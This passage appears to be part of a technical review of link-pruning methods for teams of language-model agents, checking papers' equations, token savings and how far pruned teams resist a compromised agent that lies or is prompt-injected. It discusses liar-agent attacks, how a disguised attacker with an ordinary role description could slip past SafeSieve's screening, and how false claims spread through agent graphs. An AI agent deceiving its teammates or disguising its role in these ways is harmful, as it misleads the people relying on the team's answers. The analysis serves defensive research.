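The tester's link overtakes the critic's shortly after the halfway point. History scores are shares of a total, so they are small, averaging 0.05 with 20 links. If β₁ were 1 instead of 5, the tester's link would not overtake the critic's until 86% of the way through the run. SafeSieve may have removed it by then, and a removed link never returns, so it cannot build up a history.

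The history score shares a weakness with AgentPrune's. A link can gain credit for a correct answer even if the receiving agent ignored the message, and it loses no credit when the answer is wrong.

### How SafeSieve picks the links to cut

AgentPrune ranks the links and deletes the lowest-ranked ones. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues call this greedy and argue that it can break up groups of agents that work well together. SafeSieve therefore sorts the agents into clusters before it removes anything.

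SafeSieve picks the agents whose links have the highest total score as cluster centres, using two centres for teams of up to eight agents. It then assigns every other agent to a centre by solving a 0-extension problem, which divides a network among fixed points so that the total penalty for connections between groups is as small as possible. Next, it removes links that run between clusters, touch neither centre and score below a threshold. If these are too few to meet the target, it removes the lowest-scoring links among the rest. Finally, it drops any agent whose messages no longer go to anyone, as long as more than two agents remain.

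Two of the printed equations do not match this description. The threshold is supposed to start low and rise during the run, so that pruning becomes more aggressive. The formula is

threshold = θ₀ + (θ₁ − θ₀) × [1 − exp(−k × max(t/T − 1, 0))]

Since t never exceeds T, t/T − 1 is never positive. The maximum is therefore always zero, which makes the bracket zero and keeps the threshold at θ₀ for the whole run. The threshold would rise as described if the exponent used t/T alone. The mistake has a limited effect because the target sets how many links are removed, and the threshold only influences which ones.

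SafeSieve's clustering equation is a bigger problem. It adds a penalty of 1/score for each link between clusters, so the penalty for cutting a good link is smaller than for cutting a poor one. Suppose an agent has a link with a score of 0.8 to centre A and one with a score of 0.2 to centre B. Joining A cuts the link to B and adds a penalty of 5, while joining B cuts the link to A and adds only 1.25. The printed equation therefore puts the agent with B, the centre it works with less well. Using the score itself as the penalty would give the intended result. Either the equation is misprinted or the clusters do not keep good partners together.

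In a small team, the clusters have little effect on which links are removed. Five agents with a link in each direction between every pair have 20 links. Three of the agents are not centres, so at most four links can run between clusters without touching a centre. Cutting 30% means removing six links, so at least two of them are chosen only for having the lowest scores, as in AgentPrune.

### What SafeSieve saves

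Zhang, Zhao and colleagues report that SafeSieve reduces token use by 12.4% to 27.8% "compared to peer methods". The upper figure compares SafeSieve with an unpruned complete graph on HumanEval (321,000 tokens against 444,000). SafeSieve used 15% fewer tokens than AgentPrune on HumanEval, 16% fewer on SVAMP and 21% fewer on MMLU, according to their token counts.

They also removed parts of the method one at a time and tested the result on HumanEval with DeepSeek-V3 agents:

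| Version | Clean accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| Complete graph, no pruning | 95.50% | none |
| SafeSieve | 95.01% | 27.8% |
| Without the starting score | 94.41% | 24.2% |
| Without the history score | 93.78% | 30.0% |
| Lowest-scoring links removed, no clusters | 93.13% | 29.3% |

The full SafeSieve method was the most accurate of the pruned versions on HumanEval. It beat the version without clusters by 1.88 points, which is about three of the benchmark's 164 problems, and the table gives no error ranges. This is weak support for clustering, particularly given the cost equation as printed.

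Across six benchmarks, SafeSieve averaged 94.01% with DeepSeek-V3 agents, 1.2 points ahead of AgentPrune, but its lead with GPT-4o-mini agents was only 0.3 points. For the GPT-4o-mini comparison, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues took several baseline results from the Adaptive Graph Pruning paper but left out that method. On the five benchmarks that both papers cover, Adaptive Graph Pruning averaged 89.4% and SafeSieve 88.5%. Adaptive Graph Pruning was well ahead on MMLU, while SafeSieve did better on AQuA. These results come from separate runs, so a one-point difference may mean little.

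In the team that mixed five models, SafeSieve used slightly more tokens than AgentDropout (2.44 million against 2.42 million) but cost 2% less. Cost can depend as much on which agents lose links as on how many links are removed.

### Text agents and image agents

*M3Prune* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies pruning to teams of agents that answer questions from retrieved documents containing both text and images. Some agents handle the text and others handle the images.

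The method first learns scores for the links within each group, much as AgentPrune does. It then connects every text agent to every image agent and learns scores for these links too.

In this second step, the objective includes an alignment term intended to give the two groups a consistent understanding of the task. As printed, the term compares only link scores, not the content of the messages. It rewards a text agent for having strong links to the same image agents that have strong links back to it. For spatial links, this conflicts with the ban on loops, which prevents two agents from reading each other's messages within the same round.

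M3Prune removes links after every round of discussion, taking a smaller share each time. With three rounds and an initial rate of 50%, its formula removes 36% of the remaining links after the first round, 18% after the second and 7% after the third, leaving about 49% of the original links. Most of the cuts come before the agents have had much discussion.

On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, M3Prune scored 97.41% with the Qwen-VL-Max model, against 93.66% for the best competing team. With Llama 3.2 the lead was smaller, at 86.61% to 85.39%. Shao and colleagues also tested the method's components, once by removing all communication between text and image agents and once by replacing one group of agents with dummies. These tests do not show how much of the lead comes from pruning, because neither compares the pruned team with the same team keeping all its links.

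The evidence on token use is mixed. In their abstract, Shao and colleagues claim a significant reduction, but in discussing their results they describe "a moderate increase in token usage" and note that competing teams with fixed graphs used slightly fewer tokens. In the revised version of *M3Prune*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) claim gains of 9.4% in accuracy and 23.8% in "token efficiency" over strong multi-agent baselines. Token efficiency can improve because a team answers better with the same number of tokens, so the gain does not necessarily mean that the team used 23.8% fewer tokens.

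Zhang, Chen and colleagues also define a link as redundant if removing it alone does not lower performance. If two links carry the same evidence to an agent, each is redundant by this definition, but removing both deprives the agent of that evidence.

### New links every round

DySCo, a method from Gou and Liu (2026), in *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus*, has no learning phase. Before each round, it scores every possible link from a sender to a reader:

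score = 0.30 × trust + 0.20 × confidence + 0.25 × disagreement + 0.15 × relevance − 0.10 × message cost

These are the default weights. Trust is the sender's reliability so far. Confidence is the sender's estimate, between 0 and 1, of how likely its answer is to be right. On multiple-choice questions, disagreement is 1 if the sender's and reader's answers differ and 0 otherwise. Relevance measures how useful the sender's role is to the reader for the task. Each agent reads the k highest-scoring senders, with k = 2 by default, so six agents exchange 12 messages a round instead of 30.

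After each round, DySCo moves each agent's trust score towards a mix of a verifier's score for the agent's reasoning and a measure of its agreement with the majority. All agents start each question with the same trust score, so in the main tests the "historical" reliability goes back three rounds at most. DySCo weights the final vote by trust and confidence, and stops early once the agents largely agree.

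A DySCo agent writes a separate critique of up to 120 words for each reader, so cutting links also saves output tokens.

Gou and Liu tested six GPT-3.5 agents on 300 questions from each of three benchmarks:

| Method | GSM8K | LogiQA | StrategyQA | Tokens per GSM8K question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full debate | 82.0% | 76.8% | 83.5% | 14,800 |
| Two random senders | 80.5% | 74.5% | 81.8% | 4,200 |
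| Senders chosen by trust alone | 81.8% | 75.6% | 83.1% | 4,200 |
| DySCo | 84.3% | 78.5% | 85.4% | 4,500 |

DySCo used about 70% fewer tokens than full debate and was about two points more accurate on each benchmark. It also beat choosing links at random by almost four points, whereas the learned choice that Wang and colleagues tested had no consistent advantage over random choice. But DySCo also uses a verifier and a weighted vote, so its choice of links may not explain the whole difference. Removing only the disagreement term lowered GSM8K accuracy from 84.3% to 82.1%, which suggests that the choice of links accounts for part of the gain.

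DySCo's verifier can be another language model or an external tool, such as one that checks mathematical answers, but Gou and Liu do not specify which they used when describing their experiments. If the verifier had access to the correct answers, DySCo would have had information that the other methods lacked.

They also claim that communication grows in proportion to the number of agents. This holds for a fixed k, but in their scaling test k grows with the team and is about a third of its size. Twelve agents with k = 4 exchange 48 messages a round, four times as many as six agents with k = 2. Token use rose less steeply, from 4,500 to 10,500, while full debate went from 14,800 to 58,400.

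### Where an attacker could affect the scores

None of the objectives described here includes an attacker. Scores based on correct answers can still count against an agent that lies during the learning phase, because graphs that include its links would fail more often and those links would score lower. If every agent is honest during learning and an attacker takes over one of them later, the scores contain no information about the attack. The same objectives could account for attacks if the learning runs included a lying agent, because they would then reward accuracy under attack.

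SafeSieve can penalise an attacker before the team starts, because the expert model may give a low rating to a role that looks hostile. This works only if the role description reveals the problem. An agent that passes on false claims from a poisoned document still has an ordinary role.

DySCo's scores can lead honest agents to read a liar's messages. Suppose five honest agents agree on the right answer with a confidence of 0.8, while a sixth gives a wrong answer and claims a confidence of 1. In the first round, each agent has a trust of 1/6. Before relevance and cost, an honest agent gives each other honest agent a score of 0.05 + 0.16 = 0.21 and gives the liar 0.05 + 0.20 + 0.25 = 0.50. Relevance adds at most 0.15, so if message costs are similar, the liar still scores highest. All five honest agents therefore read the liar. If each read two random senders instead, an average of only two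 of the five would read the liar.

The same rule would help if the lone dissenter were right. DySCo also lets a verifier lower the liar's trust later, and it instructs readers to treat messages from low-trust agents only as possible counterexamples. But trust has a weight of at most 0.30 when DySCo chooses senders, so a liar that keeps disagreeing confidently could still be chosen after losing most of its trust. Gou and Liu warn that overconfident agents can amplify errors, but they report no test with a lying agent.

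| Method | What it removes | When it decides | What it learns from | Attacker in the objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPrune | Links | Once, after a learning phase | The team's correct answers | No |
| AgentDropout | Agents and links | During the run, across rounds | Task results | None described |
| Adaptive Graph Pruning | Agents and links | Before each question | Example graphs chosen for accuracy | No |
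| SafeSieve | Links, then agents that nobody reads | Repeatedly during the run | Role descriptions first, correct answers later | No, but the expert model may mark down a hostile role |
| M3Prune | Links within and between text and image agents | After each round | Task results and matching link scores | No |
| RADAR | Nothing; it generates a new graph | Before each question | Effective size of the graph | None described |
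| DySCo | All but a few links per reader | Before each round | Trust, confidence, disagreement, relevance and cost | No, but trust can fall during a debate |

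## Does a pruned team hold up better when one agent lies?

AgentPrune and SafeSieve both report small losses from attacks on their pruned teams. AgentPrune also attacks an unpruned team, so its test bears directly on whether pruning helps. SafeSieve attacks three pruned teams and no unpruned one, so its test can rank pruning methods but cannot show that any of them is better than leaving the graph alone.

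### AgentPrune against a liar

Zhang and colleagues picked one agent at random from each team and kept the others in their normal roles. In the prompt attack, they gave that agent the liar's instructions quoted in the opening section and limited its replies to 100 words. In the replacement attack, the agent wrote a random letter from A to D, followed by gibberish on the topic of the question. Their figures for the liar come from MMLU, apparently with five GPT-4 agents, since the clean scores match those of the main experiments.

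Both attacks are milder than they sound. A liar has to know the right answer to be sure of avoiding it, and GPT-4 working alone got only 82.1% of the MMLU questions right. When the liar is mistaken, its lie may be the correct answer. This would happen on about 6% of questions if it chose at random among the other three letters. The agent that writes random letters is right a quarter of the time. The standard MMLU prompt also instructs the honest agents to treat other agents' reasoning as advice, to think critically about it and not to imitate it.

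| Team | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with a liar | Attack damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete graph | 83.1% | 78.4% | 4.7 points |
| Complete graph with AgentPrune | 84.7% | 83.9% | 0.8 points |

When one agent lied, the pruned graph led by 5.5 points. It already led by 1.6 points when every agent was honest, so the other 3.9 points come from the attack doing less damage. Taken at face value, these figures mean that AgentPrune removed about five-sixths of the harm.

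The results for other teams are less precise. Across the two attacks, AutoGen and DyLAN lost between 3.2% and 6.2%, and Zhang and colleagues say that AgentPrune raised their robustness "by up to 6.3%". That figure probably compares accuracy under attack with and without pruning, so it includes any accuracy that pruning added when all the agents were honest. If it measured only the reduction in damage, at least one pruned team would have done better with an attacker than without one, since neither had lost more than 6.2%. The paper's headline claim of a 3.5% to 10.8% boost under attack has the same ambiguity.

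AgentPrune made little difference to GPTSwarm. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to GPTSwarm's "inherent defenses" but don't explain what these are. GPTSwarm tunes its own links, so it may have reduced the attacker's influence before AgentPrune started, but only if the attacker was on the team during the tuning.

### How many questions the result rests on

Zhang and colleagues give neither the number of MMLU questions nor error ranges for the attack results, but their token counts suggest that the test was small. The unpruned AutoGen team wrote 89,224 tokens on MMLU. If each of five agents wrote one message per round for two rounds, averaging 50 tokens a message, the test had about 180 questions. Even if messages averaged only 20 tokens, about the length of a short sentence, it had fewer than 450.

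With 180 questions, the unpruned team's damage of 4.7 points amounts to eight or nine questions, and the pruned team's 0.8 points to one or two. With 450 questions, the 3.9-point difference in damage would have a standard error of about 3.5 points, because it depends on four measured accuracies, each with a standard error of about 1.8 points. Asking every team the same questions would reduce the standard error of the difference somewhat.

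The random choice of liar adds another source of error. In a complete graph, four agents read the first agent's message within the round, but only the summariser reads the last agent's. Zhang and colleagues do not say whether they drew a new liar for each question or one for the whole test. If they drew one for each test, the unpruned team's liar may have been in a more damaging position than the pruned team's.

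### The pruned team may have passed more messages

A larger problem is that the attack test probably compared a complete graph without temporal links to a pruned graph that had some, as the main experiments did, since its clean scores match theirs.

Five agents in a complete graph have 10 spatial links, which carry 20 messages over two rounds. If AgentPrune cuts half the links, the 5 remaining spatial links carry 10 messages, and another 10 to 13 temporal links each carry one message from the first round to the second. The total is 20 to 23 messages, about as many as before. If AgentPrune cuts 30% of the links, the total is 28 to 32. These counts exclude messages to the summariser.

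The team that suffered less damage from the attack therefore passed at least as many messages between agents as the team that suffered more. The added temporal links could explain the improvement, because in round two they let agents read honest first-round answers that they could not otherwise have seen. Testing this would require attacking three teams: one with the complete graph alone, one with the complete graph and all the temporal links, and one with the pruned version of both. Zhang and colleagues report results only for the first and third.

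AutoGen gives clearer evidence for cutting links, because the pruned team did read less. AgentPrune reduced its input tokens on MMLU by 28%. AutoGen's improvement under attack also supports pruning, though Zhang and colleagues give only a single upper limit covering both AutoGen and DyLAN.

### Does low rank explain the resistance?

Zhang and colleagues credit part of the resistance to the low-rank term, based on research into attacks on graph neural networks.

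Those attacks usually change the graph, for example by adding false friendships to a social network so that the neural network misclassifies one of the members. False links often join nodes that have little in common, which tends to raise the rank of the adjacency matrix, so a low-rank version of the graph leaves out many of them. A lying agent instead sends false messages along links that the designer put there, so the adjacency matrix is the same whether or not the agent lies.

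The term also cannot distinguish a lying agent from an honest one. In the earlier example, a temporal matrix of 25 ones had a nuclear norm of 5. Deleting everything one agent sends lowers the norm to √20, or about 4.5, whichever agent it is. Only scoring answers as right or wrong can identify the liar.

If the marks have already given the liar's links low scores, the low-rank term might still help by pushing the mask towards cutting all of them together. When AgentPrune deletes five links from the same matrix by stopping each agent from reading its own last answer, the norm rises to 8. The term therefore favours silencing one agent completely over removing the same number of links spread across all the agents.

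No published ablation tests this idea. The AgentPrune ablation covers only honest teams, as does Shao and colleagues' ablation of M3Prune, which uses the same kind of penalty. Removing the penalty from M3Prune lowered accuracy by 0.9 to 1.5 points on two benchmarks and two models. A simple test would be to train AgentPrune with and without the penalty, then attack both teams.

Testing random pruning under attack would be just as informative, because Zhang and colleagues compared their learned mask with random cuts only on honest teams. If random cuts reduced attack damage as much as learned ones, neither the mask nor its rank would explain the pruned team's resistance.

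### Was the liar present while AgentPrune learned the mask?

A mask contains no information about attacks that begin after it is made, so it matters whether the lying agent joined the team before or after the mask was made. Zhang and colleagues do not say when the agent joined in their main attack test.

One diagram in the AgentPrune paper suggests that the adversarial agent took part in the learning phase. It shows a five-agent GPTSwarm team on MMLU, in which the adversarial agent has no links in or out after pruning. AgentPrune could hardly have picked out that agent otherwise.

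The 0.8-point loss is also consistent with pruning having cut the liar off completely, which would have left a team of four honest agents. Going from five agents to three lowered MMLU accuracy by 0.2 points with AutoGen and 0.7 with GPTSwarm, so losing one useful member might by itself cause a loss of about 0.8 points.

In another example, a false message did harm without convincing anyone. A team had to name the bird in a BBC Earth video about silly animal moments. One web-browsing agent, which Zhang and colleagues had compromised, answered kakapo, and an honest one answered penguin. An inspector noticed the conflict but did not resolve it, and the final agent reported that the video featured both birds. Here, cutting the compromised agent's link would have left the final agent with only the honest agent's answer.

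AgentPrune worked as a filter against lying agents that were present during learning. This makes it a useful defence against an agent that an attacker compromises before the learning phase and that keeps lying in the same way, but not against one that turns hostile later.

The filter would also be unreliable with so little data. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation, that each link appears in about 50 of 100 trials, and that one link from the liar accounts for all 4.7 points of damage. That link would appear in about 39 successful trials and a harmless link in about 40. Chance moves each count by about five, so the harmless link would score lower more than four times in ten. The GPTSwarm diagram shows that AgentPrune can isolate an attacker, but not how often it does.

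If the liar joined after the learning phase, the result would be more impressive and more valuable to operators, who rarely know in advance which agent an attacker will reach. It would also be harder to explain. Any protection would have to come from the general shape of the graph, but the pruned graph probably passed as many messages as the complete one, so a randomly chosen liar would have had no fewer readers on average.

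A researcher could tell these cases apart by learning the mask with five honest agents, freezing the graph and then making one agent lie at a time. Reporting the five results separately would also show whether one badly placed liar accounts for most of the damage.

### SafeSieve's comparison of three pruned teams

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues attacked teams pruned by AgentPrune, AgentDropout and SafeSieve. They used the MMLU, SVAMP and HumanEval benchmarks and, judging by the scores without an attack, DeepSeek-V3 agents. They describe the attack variously as prompt injection, malicious agents and "low-quality agents", and don't give the attackers' instructions or number. They also don't make clear whether the attackers replaced honest members or joined as extra ones. If they were extra, the damage would not include the effect of losing a useful agent.

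Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say that SafeSieve typically identified the attackers within 30 batches of questions, so the attackers were present during learning. The researchers do not say whether the accuracy they report under attack includes those early batches. If not, it leaves out the period when the team was most exposed.

Each cell below gives two results for the same experiment, the first from the paper's summary table and the second from its discussion. All are attack damage in percentage points. The averages of the second set are calculated from the individual figures.

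| Method | MMLU | SVAMP | HumanEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPrune | 4.99 / 7.32 | 3.80 / 4.66 | 4.97 / 5.41 | 4.59 / 5.80 |
| AgentDropout | 1.67 / not given | 2.81 / 3.76 | 2.16 / 2.56 | 2.21 / not given |
| SafeSieve | 1.19 / 2.89 | 1.60 / 0.56 | 0.91 / 1.84 | 1.23 / 1.76 |

The paper doesn't explain the difference, and its introduction gives another figure for SafeSieve's loss, 1.23% to 1.94%. However, the ranking is the same wherever both sets have figures. SafeSieve lost the least accuracy, followed by AgentDropout and then AgentPrune.

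The choice between the two sets of figures does affect which benchmark appears most vulnerable. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues argue that it is MMLU, because it depends on knowledge, and that the arithmetic problems in SVAMP are the least vulnerable. Their discussion figures for SafeSieve support this, but in the summary table, SafeSieve and AgentDropout both lost the most on SVAMP, and AgentDropout lost the least on MMLU.

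AgentDropout's second place fits the idea that removing whole agents protects better than removing links. But the three methods also differ in how they score agents and when they prune, so we can't isolate the effect of removing agents from this comparison.

The comparison does not include an unpruned team under attack. On HumanEval with honest agents, an unpruned team scored half a point more than SafeSieve. Going by the summary table, it would also have beaten SafeSieve under attack if the same attackers had lowered its score by less than about 1.4 points. The results therefore show that SafeSieve is the most resistant of the three pruning methods, but not that it is more resistant than an unpruned team.

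### Does SafeSieve depend on attackers who announce themselves?

SafeSieve's first defence is its expert model. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues report that it gives suspicious agents weights of 0.1 to 0.3 and normal agents weights of 0.7 to 0.9. These weights put an attacker's links at the bottom of the ranking before the team answers any questions.

Pruning protects the team only if the role description reveals which agent is compromised. An attacker who can rewrite an agent's instructions may have no reason to make the change visible.

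The next table shows the difference this makes, using the scoring formula from the previous section. The numbers are invented, and the weights are the same as in the earlier example.

| Link from | Starting score | History score | Full score at the start | Halfway | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest agent | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.425 | 0.25 |
| Attacker with a hostile role description | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.175 | 0.15 |
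| Attacker with an ordinary role description | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.425 | 0.15 |

The openly hostile attacker ranks below the honest agent throughout and is among the first to lose its links. The disguised attacker ranks above the honest agent until halfway through the run, even though its messages lead to fewer correct answers. During that first half, SafeSieve could permanently cut the honest agent's links.

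The history score eventually identifies the disguised attacker, but how much of its advantage SafeSieve would keep depends on how early the pruning happens. The published experiments do not separate the effects of the starting score and the history score. The ablation without the starting score used only honest agents, so the expert model had no attacker to detect. Repeating the attack without the starting score would show how much SafeSieve relies on it. A more realistic test would keep the score but give the attackers ordinary role descriptions.

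### Two measurements of AgentPrune

The SafeSieve experiment also provides a second measurement of AgentPrune, and it is far less favourable.

| | Test by Zhang and colleagues | Test by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Five, apparently GPT-4 | DeepSeek-V3, number not given for the attack test |
| Attack | One agent told to lie | Malicious or "low-quality" agents, instructions not given |
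| AgentPrune's clean accuracy on MMLU | 84.7% | 90.99% |
| AgentPrune's attack damage on MMLU | 0.8 points | 4.99 or 7.32 points |
| Unpruned team's attack damage on MMLU | 4.7 points | Not reported |

AgentPrune lost at least six times as much accuracy in the later test as in its designers' own test, and slightly more than the unpruned GPT-4 team had lost. The SafeSieve designers had an interest in showing that their method was better, but they also knew AgentPrune well, since its first author, Guibin Zhang, is a co-author of the SafeSieve paper.

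The attacks may have differed in strength. More attackers or more persuasive instructions could explain the whole gap, and an unpruned DeepSeek-V3 team might have lost far more than five points against a stronger attack. The released AgentPrune code also cuts links during training instead of once at the end, so the two tests may have used different procedures. The gap could also be due to chance, since the earlier test seems to have included few questions.

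The models date from 2023 and 2024. Newer models may be harder to mislead, which would reduce the damage to both pruned and unpruned teams, but a newer model playing the liar would also lie more convincingly. Operators using AgentPrune with current models would have to measure the damage on their own teams, with an unpruned team as a control.

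## How does the number of links affect how far a false message spreads?

The AgentPrune and SafeSieve experiments compared only a few graphs, so they cannot show how the harm from a false message changes as a team gains or loses links. Other researchers have compared graphs of different densities, and one group has worked out mathematically when a false claim should spread.

A link between agents can carry either an error or the evidence that refutes it. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025), a taxonomy of the risks that arise when language models talk to one another, argues that dense networks spread errors quickly, while sparse ones contain errors but make it harder for the group to correct them.

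In the five-agent team from the opening section, suppose E answers a true-or-false question with the majority of its own answer and the answers it reads, and tosses a coin if they tie. Each honest agent is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, and the compromised agent B is always wrong.

| Whose answers E reads | E's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Three honest agents and B | 81.9% |
| Three honest agents | 89.6% |
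| Two honest agents and B | 70.4% |
| Nobody's | 80.0% |

Cutting B's link raises E's accuracy by almost eight points, but cutting an honest agent's link lowers it by more than eleven. An operator who does not know which agent is lying and cuts one of the four links at random lowers E's accuracy to 75.2% on average.

### Early measurements across graph shapes

*NetSafe* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is an early comparison of graph shapes under attack. Six GPT-4o-mini agents debated for ten rounds, and each agent read its neighbours' answers from the previous round, so all the links were temporal. One agent was an attacker, instructed to defend a wrong answer and explain why the others were mistaken. Yu and colleagues scored only the five honest agents, so the losses come from agents believing the lie and exclude the attacker's own vote.

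The next table shows how many points of accuracy the honest agents lost from the first round, before they had read anything, to the tenth. The figures come from the version published in 2025.

| Graph | Pairs of agents that read each other | Agents reading the attacker | Loss on factual statements | Loss on commonsense questions | Loss on maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 5 | 1 | 9.3 | −0.5 | 2.8 |
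| Ring | 6 | 2 | 15.7 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Tree | 5 | 2 | 18.8 | 5.7 | 4.6 |
| Star | 10 | 5 | 28.2 | 10.6 | 2.0 |
| Complete | 15 | 5 | 13.7 | 5.4 | 1.2 |

Accuracy losses did not rise with the number of links in Yu and colleagues' tests, although they concluded that highly connected networks are more vulnerable. The complete graph has the most links, but it lost about half as much accuracy as the star on two of the tests and the least of any network on maths. Their headline figure, a 29.7% drop in the star, is its 28.2-point loss on factual statements divided by its starting accuracy.

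The attacker's position explains part of this. The second and third columns are inferred from centrality scores in the NetSafe appendix, which measure how well connected the attacker is. These scores match an attacker at the end of the chain, at the top of the tree and at the centre of the star. The chain may therefore have done well mainly because only one agent read the attacker's messages.

The scores also show that the five outer agents of the "star" were linked in a ring. The published score for its centre is 0.544, which matches that structure, while the centre of a plain six-agent star would score 0.707. In both this star and the complete graph, all five honest agents read the attacker. The only difference is that each honest agent reads two other honest agents in the star and four in the complete graph. Losses were smaller in the complete graph on all three tests.

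That advantage depends on honest agents being in the majority. On the maths problems, the complete graph's accuracy fell from 89.38% with no attackers to 44.25% when five of the six agents were attackers and the one honest agent read messages from all of them.

A false message also has to be persuasive to spread. When the attacker defended prejudiced stereotypes, the honest agents still scored at least 99.8% after ten rounds in every graph. Factual quibbles worked better. In one example, two attackers in a complete graph argued that "energy cannot be created or destroyed" misstates the first law of thermodynamics because it leaves out that energy changes form. One honest agent accepted the statement in the first round, but by the fourth it had changed its answer to false, which it still gave in the tenth.

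The 2024 abstract also claimed that networks are safer when agents are further from the attacker on average. The 2025 abstract drops this claim. Of the three graph measures in the published version, the share of shortest paths that run through the attacker matched the measured ranking best, but the average rank correlation was only 0.37.

### Injecting wrong answers and right ones

*Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, by Shen, Liu and colleagues, measures the two effects of a link separately. A team of six GPT-3.5 agents with different roles answered MMLU questions. For each graph, the researchers collected 500 questions that the team got right and 500 that it got wrong.

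To measure how errors spread, they started from a complete graph and removed links at random until only a chain remained. At each density, they changed one agent's instructions so that it gave a wrong answer, and checked whether the team's final answer changed from right to wrong. To measure how useful information spreads, they started from a chain and added links until the graph was complete. This time they gave one agent the correct answer and checked whether the team's answer changed from wrong to right.

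They combined the results into one score per graph, averaged over the agents:

score = (1/N) × sum over agents of (1 if changing that agent's output changes the team's result, otherwise 0) / √d

Here N is the number of agents and d is the number of links an agent has. Dividing by √d reduces the weight of well-connected agents.

Errors spread most in the complete graph, and the chain scored up to 19% lower. Correct answers also spread most in the complete graph, which scored 10.5% higher than the chain.

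Dividing by √d makes the effect of density look smaller than it is. If changing any agent's output always changed the team's answer, the complete graph would score 1/√5, or 0.45. The chain would score 0.80, because its two end agents have one link each and the other four have two. If the published percentages are relative changes and the agents' influence is about equal, a wrong answer changed the complete graph's result more than twice as often as the chain's, and a correct answer changed it about twice as often.

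Without injected answers, accuracy on MMLU was highest at intermediate link densities. Shen and colleagues explain that a moderately sparse graph blocks many errors but still lets useful information through. They recommend dense links around accurate agents and few links around error-prone ones, which requires the designer to know which agents are accurate.

This result is for clean accuracy. In the same experiment, the chain best resisted an injected error, so the best graph was different for each goal. In a separate test of clean accuracy on 1,000 MMLU questions, a five-agent chain scored 63.3% and a complete graph 61.8%, a difference within the margin of error for a test of that size.

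Shen and colleagues also found that graphs from AgentPrune and AgentDropout handled the two effects no better than moderately sparse random graphs. Wang and colleagues similarly found that choosing peers at random did as well as learned choice.

### Combining a sparse and a dense graph

EIB-Learner, short for Error-Insight Balanced Learner, is the method that Shen and colleagues built on these findings. It creates a graph for each question in four steps:

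1. A small text model turns the question and each agent's role description into a list of numbers.
2. Two graph neural networks process these numbers. One passes information along a chain, to imitate a graph that suppresses errors, and the other along a complete graph, to imitate one that spreads useful information.
3. Each network gives every pair of agents a link score between 0 and 1.
4. A third, smaller network reads the question and decides how much weight each set of scores gets.

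The final link score is

dense weight × dense score + sparse weight × sparse score

where the two weights add up to 1. If a link scores 0.9 in the dense network and 0.3 in the sparse one, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 give it a final score of 0.72. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the score is 0.42. The method uses the final scores as probabilities to draw the actual graph.

EIB-Learner is trained on 40 or 60 questions with the same policy gradient as AgentPrune. No agent lies during training, and errors are not labelled for either network. The "error suppression" network differs from the other only by passing information along a chain. The scores are also the same in both directions, so EIB-Learner cannot learn that the critic should read the programmer's messages but the programmer should not read the critic's.

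In tests with GPT-4o agents and a summariser, EIB-Learner averaged 91.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 90.0% for G-Designer, 88.1% for AgentPrune, 85.3% for a random graph, 84.5% for a chain and 82.2% for a complete graph. Its two-point lead over G-Designer on MMLU amounts to three questions, because that test had only 153. EIB-Learner used about as many tokens as G-Designer, even though it is not designed to make the graph sparse.

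Removing the dense network lowered average accuracy on three benchmarks by 3.6 points, compared with 1.8 points for the sparse one. For teams of honest agents, spreading useful information therefore seems to have mattered more than suppressing errors.

Shen and colleagues then attacked one agent in each team with an adversarial prompt. EIB-Learner's accuracy dropped by 1.24%, the least of any method, while the accuracy of simple graphs such as the chain and the tree dropped by up to 11.8%. This is hard to reconcile with the injection experiment, in which the chain resisted errors best. Shen and colleagues do not explain the difference, but the attack test used stronger models and a summariser, and the chain may be especially sensitive to which agent the attacker controls. The conflict is a reason not to treat the chain's result with GPT-3.5 as a general rule.

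### Ring, complete and scale-free graphs

Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, tested newer models. His teams had six agents based on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, which answered 1,317 factual questions over five rounds. He compared a ring, a complete graph and a scale-free graph, in which a few hub agents have most of the links. These are the results under attack without any defence:

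| Graph | Accuracy | False claims | Growth in false claims from first to last round | Reproduction factor | Average cascade size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 84.2% | 9.1% | 1.18 times | 0.86 | 2.1 |
| Complete | 80.8% | 12.6% | 1.37 times | 1.13 | 4.8 |
| Scale-free | 79.5% | 13.9% | 1.45 times | 1.21 | 5.6 |

The ring did best, which fits the idea that having fewer links limits the spread of errors. But the scale-free graph did worse than the complete graph despite having fewer links. Jamshidi attributes this to the hubs, which pass false claims on to large parts of the team. The NetSafe result for an attacker at the centre of a star is consistent with this explanation.

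He estimates the probability that each agent adopts a claim from each other agent, using a formula based on the sender's confidence, how much the two agents disagree and the structure of the graph. His reproduction factor is the sum of these probabilities divided by the number of agents. That works if all agents have similar numbers of links, but can give the wrong answer for a graph with hubs. In a six-agent star where every link has an adoption probability of 0.5, the formula gives 0.83, which suggests that a false claim will die out. But the claim grows in his model if the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of probabilities is above 1, and here it is 1.12.

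Some of the results also conflict. With no attack, the reproduction factor is 0.34 in one table and 0.04 in another. With one compromised agent it is about 1.04, which should mean that the false claim spreads. But the rate at which agents adopted false claims fell from 18.3% in the first round to 15.0% in the second. The ranking of the three graphs is more trustworthy than the exact values.

### When does one false claim multiply?

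Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, adapt a model of infectious disease to follow one false claim through a team of agents. At any time, each agent is in one of four states: it has not met the claim, has received it without repeating it, is repeating it as true, or has rejected it and still has the correction available. An observer can identify these states from the agents' messages, without knowing what a model "believes".

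If all agents are alike and every link delivers the same exposure, the reproduction factor is

R = q × τ × λ

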